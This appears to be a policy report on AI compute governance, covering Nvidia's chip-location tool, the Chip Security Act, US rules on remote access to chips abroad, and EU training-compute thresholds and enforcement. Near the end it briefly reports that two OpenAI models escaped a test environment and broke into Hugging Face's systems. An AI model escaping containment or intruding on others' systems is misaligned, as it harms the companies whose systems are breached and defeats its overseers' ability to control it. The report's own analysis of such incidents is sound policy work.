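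Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. That is less than 2 per cent of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Exports are a fairer comparison, because most chips stay in the United States. Epoch AI places about 28 per cent of new computing power since 2022 outside the country. If the same share of Nvidia's chips goes abroad, 100,000 would be around 6 per cent of a year's exports. The share covered could be lower, because the total may include chips at American sites. For comparison, Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000 chips.

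Coverage should grow quickly if Nvidia enforces the new rule, which seems to be aimed mainly at companies like Megaspeed. The rule may not cover a buyer that claims the chips are for its own use. Nvidia also runs the servers that check the locations, and it loses a customer if the results look suspicious. The Bureau's audits matter because they would let someone without a stake in the sale compare the tool's results with shipping records.

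### The Chip Security Act

A company can withdraw a voluntary policy when political attention fades, and other chipmakers do not have to copy it. The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check a legal condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, led a House version.

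The bill does not require timed replies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's reading of the version that passed committee, points out that periodic on-site audits would also satisfy the bill and that the Commerce Department chooses the mechanism. If the department chose company declarations, another option, the law could take effect without producing any new evidence of where chips are. But the bill requires "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip, and a shell company's signature seems unlikely to meet that standard.

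The department would have one year to impose the requirement. The original bill gave it 180 days, but the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows that lawmakers struck out that figure in July 2025. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the requirement would be due at the end of 2027. The department would also have a year to write a rule that companies must tell the Bureau when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still outside restricted countries, or when someone seems to have tampered with it. If the department chose a mechanism based on timed replies, companies would therefore have to report a chip that stopped replying.

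Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, and it could decide not to require them. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move servers between sites. Audits and timed replies both depend on a register of every exported chip's location and user, which the bill allows the department to keep but does not require.

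The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, so it had support in Congress before the Nvidia scandal. A former congressional staff member quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* said Nvidia was one of the bill's main opponents, and an advocate of the bill said the remaining hurdle was the White House. By early December the bill was in the same pending defence package as the MATCH Act.

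The Bureau would need little money to set up the system. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, expected the bill to require ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would mostly write rules, process licences and prepare reports, but following up alerts could take many more people. Suppose a million exported chips are connected and one in a thousand fails a check each month for an innocent reason, such as a change in internet routing. The Bureau would then receive 1,000 false alerts a month. It completed only 1,840 end-use checks in all of fiscal 2025. Repeating the test over several days would remove many false alarms, and failures at one site would often share a cause. But officials would still have to visit some of the remaining sites, with the host government's permission.

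### Whether tracking is infeasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the magazine's report.

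Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his recollection of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's public record is stronger evidence. By May 2025 it had acknowledged that it could develop software to transmit limited data, including location. Reuters reported that month that Google was already tracking its own AI chips for security. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and confirmed that it could show which country a chip was in. Three months later, Nvidia's trade association was still calling tracking untested.

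The association may have meant something harder than finding a cooperative customer's chips. A tracking system for export control has to work across many chipmakers and resellers, and against owners who want to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software that times replies as achievable in the near term, but says versions with strong resistance to tampering still need research. Chips already in use may be a particular problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that the H100 is secure enough against an owner who reinstalls old firmware, the basic software that runs the chip.

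These different goals help explain why estimates of the time needed vary so much. IAPS has suggested that a software update could take as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to four years for timed replies. Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. A one-year deadline is therefore reasonable for software on newer chips but too short for redesigned hardware. Because the bill also permits audits, which officials already carry out, it must be technically feasible as a whole.

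Much of the industry's resistance was not about engineering. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that when MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about tracking in early October 2026, the company avoided the question and said investigators and journalists had found only insignificant diversion. This is an argument that tracking is unnecessary, and it is hard to reconcile with the court cases and Epoch AI's estimates. Trade groups had also asked for proof that the technology worked at a global scale before Congress required it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because the same groups oppose the deployment that would supply the proof.

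Nvidia made its tool compulsory for some customers about three weeks after the scandal over its chief executive broke. No new law required this, and the tool had existed for almost a year. The timing suggests that Nvidia had been unwilling to impose tracking, although voluntary use may also have made the tool more dependable. Its reluctance makes commercial sense, since a chipmaker may lose customers if it starts tracking them before its competitors track theirs.

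The government was hesitant too. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for exploring location verification, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the government wants to restrict China's access. Four months after the plan was released, the president approved H200 sales to China.

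### Security, trust and surveillance

Critics object that any mechanism the government requires could give attackers a way in. Nvidia has said there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that lawmakers might go on to demand kill switches. Critics also compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American proposal that would have given the government access to encrypted communications. Supporters answer that a timed reply gives no access to the data on a chip and that the bill contains no power to switch a chip off. Chips already report their temperature and power use to their operators.

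The reply is convincing about backdoors, but verifying location still adds some risk. Most data centres block unexpected messages from outside, so operators would have to make an exception for the landmarks, and attackers look for such exceptions. This risk seems small compared with those a cloud company already accepts by letting customers run their own programs on its machines. It would grow if the mechanism could also change how the chip works.

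American companies also worry about losing foreign customers. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that it could track and remotely disable its chips, citing American lawmakers' call for tracking, according to Fortune (2025). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, argues in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that allies are already looking for alternatives to American technology because of privacy and security fears, which it considers unfounded. If enough allies switched to Huawei's chips, American companies would lose sales and the United States would lose the ability to track the chips those allies use.

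For now, few buyers can choose Huawei over Nvidia, because Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's. Tracking could help foreign customers by giving Washington a reason to relax broader restrictions. A data-centre operator in Malaysia that now needs an American licence might well prefer tracked chips to having its application refused. But tracking would help such customers only if American officials eased restrictions on buyers who accept it, and the bill does not require them to.

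The fear of surveillance is partly a fear that location checks will lead to more intrusive ones. Landmarks reveal roughly where a chip is but not what it is doing, so the method discloses less than a phone does about its owner. But the trade group complained that one version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting on the tasks that chips perform. Foreign companies would have good reason to object to that. Limiting the mechanism to location by law would largely meet the concern, but other agencies would have to find out who was renting the chips.

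### Licences to operate a chip

Even with a perfect location system, officials would only learn that a chip had reached China. They could then investigate the seller and refuse further exports, but the chip would keep working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. In May 2025, he similarly wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

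An authority could issue each chip a signed digital permit that expires after a fixed period or amount of use. The chip would check the signature with a key that its owner cannot change, and would stop or slow down without a valid permit. Before each renewal, the authority could require the chip to send a timed reply from an approved location. A smuggler could not avoid this check by keeping the chip offline, because its permit would eventually expire.

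Operating licences would give governments some control over chips after sale, much as ASML has over machines that need its servicing. Smuggled chips would lose much of their value on the black market because buyers could not know how long they would run.

Requiring a licence for a chip to run would also give smugglers and governments a much stronger reason to break the chip's protection. A false location report hides one violation, but a way around the licence would make every stolen or smuggled chip of that model usable. The hardware would have to resist attackers who have the chip in their own laboratory, and present designs are weakest against such attacks. The requirement also mostly couldn't be applied to chips already sold.

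The objections that are weak against timed replies are much stronger against a licensing system. Such a system is effectively a kill switch, and an error or a successful attack on it could shut down data centres in many countries at once. A foreign government would also have to trust that Washington would never withhold renewals in a trade dispute. Washington would struggle to give that assurance after trading away the H20 ban. An independent body could issue the licences under published rules, but American officials would then have to give up some of the control that makes the idea attractive to them.

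## Controlling who rents computing power abroad

A chip in a Malaysian data centre can pass every location check while it trains a model for a company in Beijing. The company rents time on the chip, sends its data over the internet and gets the results back, so no goods cross a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began openly restricting such rentals on 19 November 2026, under a rule that requires exporters to find out who will use a foreign data centre. Providers can measure how much compute they rent out, but a determined customer can hide its identity. It is unclear whether Congress has given the Bureau the power to enforce the whole rule.

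Renting computing power abroad grew as the United States tightened its controls on chip sales. National Law Review (2026), a legal news site, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers who could not buy the chips themselves. For Washington, renting is less bad than smuggling in one respect, because the provider keeps the chip and can cut the customer off. Nobody can do that once a smuggler has delivered a server to Shanghai. But a provider will only cut off a customer if it knows who the customer is and has a reason to refuse the business.

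### What needs a licence

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An exporter counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the data centre will provide this computing power. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

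An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP (speed multiplied by bit length) is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,800). Fewer newer chips are needed to reach it, according to figures from National Law Review.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
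| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The 758 H100s would fit in 95 servers and draw about one megawatt before cooling. Cloud companies were already building 20,000-chip clusters in early 2024, and 758 chips would make up less than 4 per cent of one. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally replaced, would have let each customer buy more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence. A threshold this low covers many customers who are far from training a leading model, and each may add to the Bureau's licensing work.

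The threshold applies to the computing power that the listed companies can use, so a data centre with 50,000 chips stays below it if those companies rent only a few hundred. Operators have to add up the computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites that pool their work over a physical or digital network. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by offering a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Singapore and another 400 at a linked site in Jakarta.

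Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says the rule does not settle whether operators must add up the computing power that separate restricted companies can access. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s, each has about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have more than 14 million.

An exception covers computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content. The exporter must report the arrangement to the Bureau, and the system may not generate new content. A Chinese online shop could therefore rent thousands of chips to choose which products to show its customers. The same chips could train a language model, so the exception depends on someone checking how the customer uses them.

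The same rule requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. American-owned buyers are exempt only if their suppliers send the Bureau monthly reports and the buyers don't rent too much computing power to Chinese companies. Officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with the Bureau, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This gives the five governments a reason to enforce their own controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a separate requirement, with an exemption for approved companies.

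### Knowing the customer's customer

Exporters must now obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the Bureau will presume that the exporter knows the chips are for a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Previously, a supplier had less reason to ask, because not knowing could help its defence.

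A data centre may have to check its customers' clients as well as the customers themselves. A licence may also be needed if a Singaporean company rents the chips and then trains a model for a Chinese company, or merely supplies models to a Chinese company. The data centre would usually have to learn this from its customer, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some companies will have to rewrite their contracts to get the information.

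These know-your-customer checks should identify Chinese subsidiaries that are open about their ownership, but they are much less likely to expose a company that hides it. American investigators with legal powers have spent two years on Megaspeed and are still examining whether it is Chinese in practice. A cloud company's sales staff are unlikely to do better with a form and a company register. But a large supplier that risks a penalty may turn away a customer whose ownership it cannot establish.

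### Ninety days to get a licence

The rule can also cover chips already abroad. The Bureau treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chip stays in the same rack. This applies to whoever holds the chip, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to companies from the listed countries need a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue. Applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant", but WilmerHale thinks the Bureau probably means the 12 million TPP threshold.

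The deadline will be hard to meet. If the Bureau took 62 days, its 2025 average, an operator that applied on 15 December would get an answer two days before the deadline. Exporters who sell mainly to China have usually waited longer. If the Bureau falls behind, operators will have to drop Chinese customers or risk breaking the rule, even if officials would eventually have approved the arrangement.

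### Whether the restriction already existed

American export control law covers the export of goods, software and technology, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. In a letter to a company that had asked about cloud computing, BIS (2009) concluded that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. Providers therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The main exception was for providers who knew their service would directly help someone develop missiles or chemical or biological weapons.

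BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs used online. A foreign user who sends data to an American server and gets results back has not received the software, so no software has been exported.

In November 2023 the Bureau began to require a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. This clearly covered a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. In the preamble to the 2026 rule, the Bureau argues that it also covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, and chips for a data centre where such a company had remote use of more than half of the computing power. The Bureau writes that the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments to the listed companies, and asks those who violated it to report themselves.

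Unlike the new threshold, the older test depends on a company's share of a data centre. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a Chinese company could rent 4,900 without becoming the main user, but that is more than six times the new limit. In one with only 500, it could rent every chip and stay below the new limit but would fail the older test. Nvidia seems to have expected something similar to the older test. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that earlier in November Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

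The Bureau's own conduct makes its account of the 2023 rule hard to accept. Mondaq reported that in May 2025 the Bureau called the supply of chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. A red flag is a reason for further checks, not a violation in itself. If the 2023 rule already covered such arrangements whenever the Chinese firm was the main user, it is odd that the Bureau described them only as a red flag.

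The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power to regulate remote access, according to WilmerHale. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it has not become law. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) said at the time that the Bureau did not consider cloud services to be exports. The Bureau's support for the bill suggests that officials doubted they already had this power, though an agency might also ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has.

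### The May 2026 guidance

Exporters were not even sure whether they could sell chips to Chinese subsidiaries. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement to another part of the regulations, and the Bureau then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Companies were therefore unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied, and the Bureau acknowledged in guidance of 31 May 2026 that it had "received questions" about this (Holland & Knight, 2026).

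The Bureau answered that the requirement had applied since November 2023. A seller therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, just as it did to supply the parent in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) said the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback of the Diffusion Rule had created. If that is right, the Bureau had left exporters unsure for a year about a basic part of its China controls.

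The guidance also weakens the Bureau's later argument about renting. If companies needed to be told whether they could sell chips to a Chinese subsidiary, the Bureau will find it harder to argue that they should have known the same rule covered a Chinese customer who only rented remote access to the chips.

### What a court might ask

The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in *Loper Bright*, that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and need not defer to an agency's interpretation. Export control law shields most of the Bureau's decisions from ordinary lawsuits, so a court might first consider the rule when a company contests a penalty, and its ruling could depend on what that company did.

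The Bureau's legal position is strongest when someone exports a new chip. The chip is a physical product leaving a country, and export controls have long depended on how the buyer will use a product. A court would probably accept that the Bureau can refuse a shipment to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies.

The case is harder when a Malaysian operator already has the chips and then takes on a Chinese customer. The Bureau's regulations count a change in a product's end use or end user as a transfer within a country. But the operator could argue that it had been renting out computing power all along, and that the Bureau had said for nearly eighteen years that its rules did not cover this service. A court might also ask whether Congress intended the law to govern a service that one foreign company provides to another.

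The Bureau would find it hardest to penalise a company for rentals before November 2026. A court would ask whether the company had fair notice that its conduct was illegal, and the 2009 letter, the red-flag policy and the support for a new law all suggest that it did not. The Bureau could reply that the 2009 letter was about companies that provide a service, while the 2023 rule was about those that export chips. This reply is reasonable where a supplier knowingly equipped a data centre for a single Chinese company, but weaker where that company was one of several customers.

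The limits of the Bureau's authority also leave a gap. The new rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips in American data centres, as National Law Review points out. A Chinese company that now needs a licence to rent a thousand H100s in Singapore could still rent them in Virginia without breaking this rule.

Congress could settle part of the dispute. Lau and colleagues report that the revised AI Overwatch Act would ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. If passed, the act would provide clearer authority over those chips from then on, but it would not settle what the 2023 rule meant.

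### What a cloud provider can see

The company that asked the Bureau about cloud computing in 2008 said it could not see what programs customers ran or tell which machine a customer was using. In January 2009, the Bureau replied, accepting that one of its restrictions on access to computers was impractical in those conditions, and did not apply it. Its lenient policy was therefore based partly on what was technically possible at the time.

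According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud companies can see the type and number of chips a customer uses, how many hours it uses them, how the chips are networked and how much power they draw. Providers already collect this information for billing and fraud detection. It is enough to apply the threshold to a known customer, such as a Chinese firm billed for 800 H100s.

Working out what the customer is doing with the chips is harder. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI training from signs such as power use, network traffic and how heavily a program uses the chips' memory. The classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, without anyone reading the customer's code or data.

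That result comes from cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the method against a customer who disguises training as other work, for example by changing its pattern of power use. Accuracy also falls when a customer splits the training among several providers. Even in good conditions there may be many false alarms. Suppose 500 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind of job. It would flag 475 training jobs, but also 475 others by mistake.

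The classifier also draws a coarser distinction than the rule often requires. It separates AI training from other computing, but a recommender system is itself an AI model, so a provider checking whether a customer qualifies for the exception would have to tell the training of a recommender from the training of a chatbot.

Electricity readings are even less specific to AI training. Training the language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation can also draw steady power for weeks. No published study has measured how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

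A customer who wants to avoid the threshold would probably find it easier to split the work than to disguise it. A Chinese company could rent 400 H100s from each of two unrelated providers. Each provider would see about 6.3 million TPP, little more than half the limit, although the total would be 12.7 million. Training one model across distant sites is slower and harder, but the company could train separate models or run finished ones without connecting the sites.

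Under one proposal, providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a set limit. This would help catch a customer who rents gradually from one provider. If a customer used several providers, someone would have to combine their records and recognise the same company behind different names, which better monitoring of the chips would not achieve.

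### Who wanted the rule

BIS's announcement in *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually announce their own rules this way, and WilmerHale sees it as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. This fits Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the Megaspeed case, in which his department and several others wanted to act but Commerce did not.

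Lawyers called the rule long-awaited when it appeared. The Bureau released it four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and less than three weeks after the scandal broke. It runs to 132 pages, so officials had probably written much of it before the scandal. Most likely, the Treasury and the council already wanted the rule, and the scandal made it harder for others in the government to delay it.

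The Bureau's argument that the restriction already existed is awkward for Commerce. If the 2023 rule did cover data centres that mainly served one Chinese company, the Bureau left that part of it largely unenforced for three years while the rental business grew in public. If it did not, the government needed new rules or a new law, and took until November 2026 to act. More inspectors would not have solved either problem.

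Commerce still has to run a system that other departments designed. Its officials will decide applications case by case, and they can also require a licence for particular shipments by writing to individual companies. They could use these powers to end most large rentals to Chinese companies, or they could approve enough applications to let the business continue.

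## Training-compute thresholds in the European Union and the United States

A government can order AI developers in its own market to hand over information, and fine them for refusing, without having to trace chips or persuade a foreign customs service to help. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to do this with developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations (FLOP) to train. But it relies on those developers to report their own compute, and only about 40 officials oversee the most advanced models. The United States had its own reporting scheme until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York have since passed laws with a threshold ten times as high as the EU's.

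### What the European threshold triggers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

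The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The risks include help with chemical or biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

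A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold or it learns that the model will. Developers have to reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but it has to supply the evidence and cannot rely on its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

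These duties apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. As long as the company wants European customers, this largely solves the problem of limited reach abroad that hampers export controls. But much of the evidence about compute is in data centres outside Europe, which EU officials have no automatic right to enter.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying four numbers:

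C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations a second, so a developer that runs 5,000 H100s for 60 days (5.18 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation uses 5,000 × 5.18 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method starts from the model:

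C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). For each token, the computer performs two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 110 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 110 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12, or about 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

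These two results could easily describe the same training run, yet they fall narrowly on opposite sides of the threshold. The hardware estimate is especially sensitive to utilisation. At 35 per cent, the 5,000 chips would perform 9.1 × 10^24 operations, and at 50 per cent it would be 1.3 × 10^25.

The European Commission lets providers use any method to estimate training compute if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

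A provider's training-compute total includes fine-tuning after the main run and generating synthetic training data, unless that data is public. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used for all 100 counts. A provider that starts from an existing model's parameters must add the compute that went into them. Providers can leave out safety tests and failed experiments, because these do not directly improve the model.

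Unlike the American TPP measure, the Commission's method counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak in the formula would report about half the true total.

### What an inspector could check

Neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to confirm the compute figures that developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The notification to the European Commission gives the compute total to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it.

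An inspector can check the arithmetic behind a compute estimate. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by RTR, the Austrian regulator, of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Meta has published the model's size, 405 billion parameters, and the amount of training data, about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the second formula gives the same result from these figures. Meta also reported about 31 million hours of H100 use, which matches that result if the chips ran at a plausible 35 per cent or so of their peak. This check would catch a careless error, but Meta supplied all three figures, and a dishonest company could choose figures that agree.

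An inspector with access to a finished model can count its parameters but cannot tell from it how many tokens the developer used in training. A cloud company's billing records would provide some independent evidence of the training compute, but not if the developer owns its chips.

Electricity records are less precise. The 5,000 H100s in the example would draw about 6.4 megawatts and use 9 gigawatt-hours over 60 days, excluding cooling. A large data centre can draw more than 15 times as much power, so the run would not stand out in the centre's total consumption. Software that recognises AI training would help if the company cooperated, and meters built into chips might one day count operations directly.

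This weakness probably matters little for the leading developers. Their newest models are presumably far above 10^25 FLOP, so a 30 per cent error would not change their duties, and they could hardly claim to be below the threshold. Companies near the threshold have more reason to choose a low estimate. No false compute report has come to light, but one probably wouldn't without independent checks.

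In November 2026, a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Claims about safety are even harder to verify. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers largely decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the choices that providers must disclose, and Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

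### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order safety measures and have a model withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

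The Office has more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Press counts were slightly lower when the new powers took effect. For example, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the figure at 36. An AI researcher quoted in the Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from Dagens PS, thought overseeing the most capable models would probably take more than 150 people.

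Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together have 71 people, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027. Even with every post filled, they would have fewer people combined than the researcher thought necessary for the most capable models alone. The Office can also call on a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a panel of 60 independent experts.

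A team of forty is still larger, relative to its task, than the Bureau of Industry and Security's team for chips. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and they are easy to find. But each case requires unusual expertise, because officials have to judge whether a laboratory's tests would reveal a dangerous ability that its own researchers may have missed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

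The Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

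Another set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. These companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law. The requests had to include a warning that the Commission can fine a company for false, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. It asked how many had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, had complained that the EU learned of the break-in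 from a company blog post.

By late November, the Commission's only known enforcement step was to ask questions. The open letter's signatories wanted it to follow up with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case against a large company, so the absence of fines is only weak evidence that the Commission was unable or unwilling to act.

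The July break-in also exposed a limit in the law that more staff would not fix. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how far the Commission could act, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

### Too few experts or too little will

The EU AI Office is short of experts, partly because fixed EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that two rounds of recruitment brought in just 27 technology specialists.

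The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, when it was preparing for enforcement. The head of the whole AI Office ran it in the meantime. The Croatian tportal report *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* says the Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Pay explains this long vacancy less easily. Leaders who considered the unit's work urgent would probably have filled the post sooner.

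The postponement of other rules in the Act is clearer evidence of reluctance. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The New York Times attributed the Act's slow implementation partly to fears about European competitiveness.

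But the amendment left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms. It also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising certain AI systems built on those models. For these systems, the Office can carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for as long as a violation continues, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European politicians were therefore willing to ease the burden on many ordinary businesses while keeping the duties on the largest developers, most of which are American.

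Enforcing those duties could provoke retaliation from the United States. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. This may be a sensible way for a small office to learn from companies, or a way to avoid a dispute with Washington.

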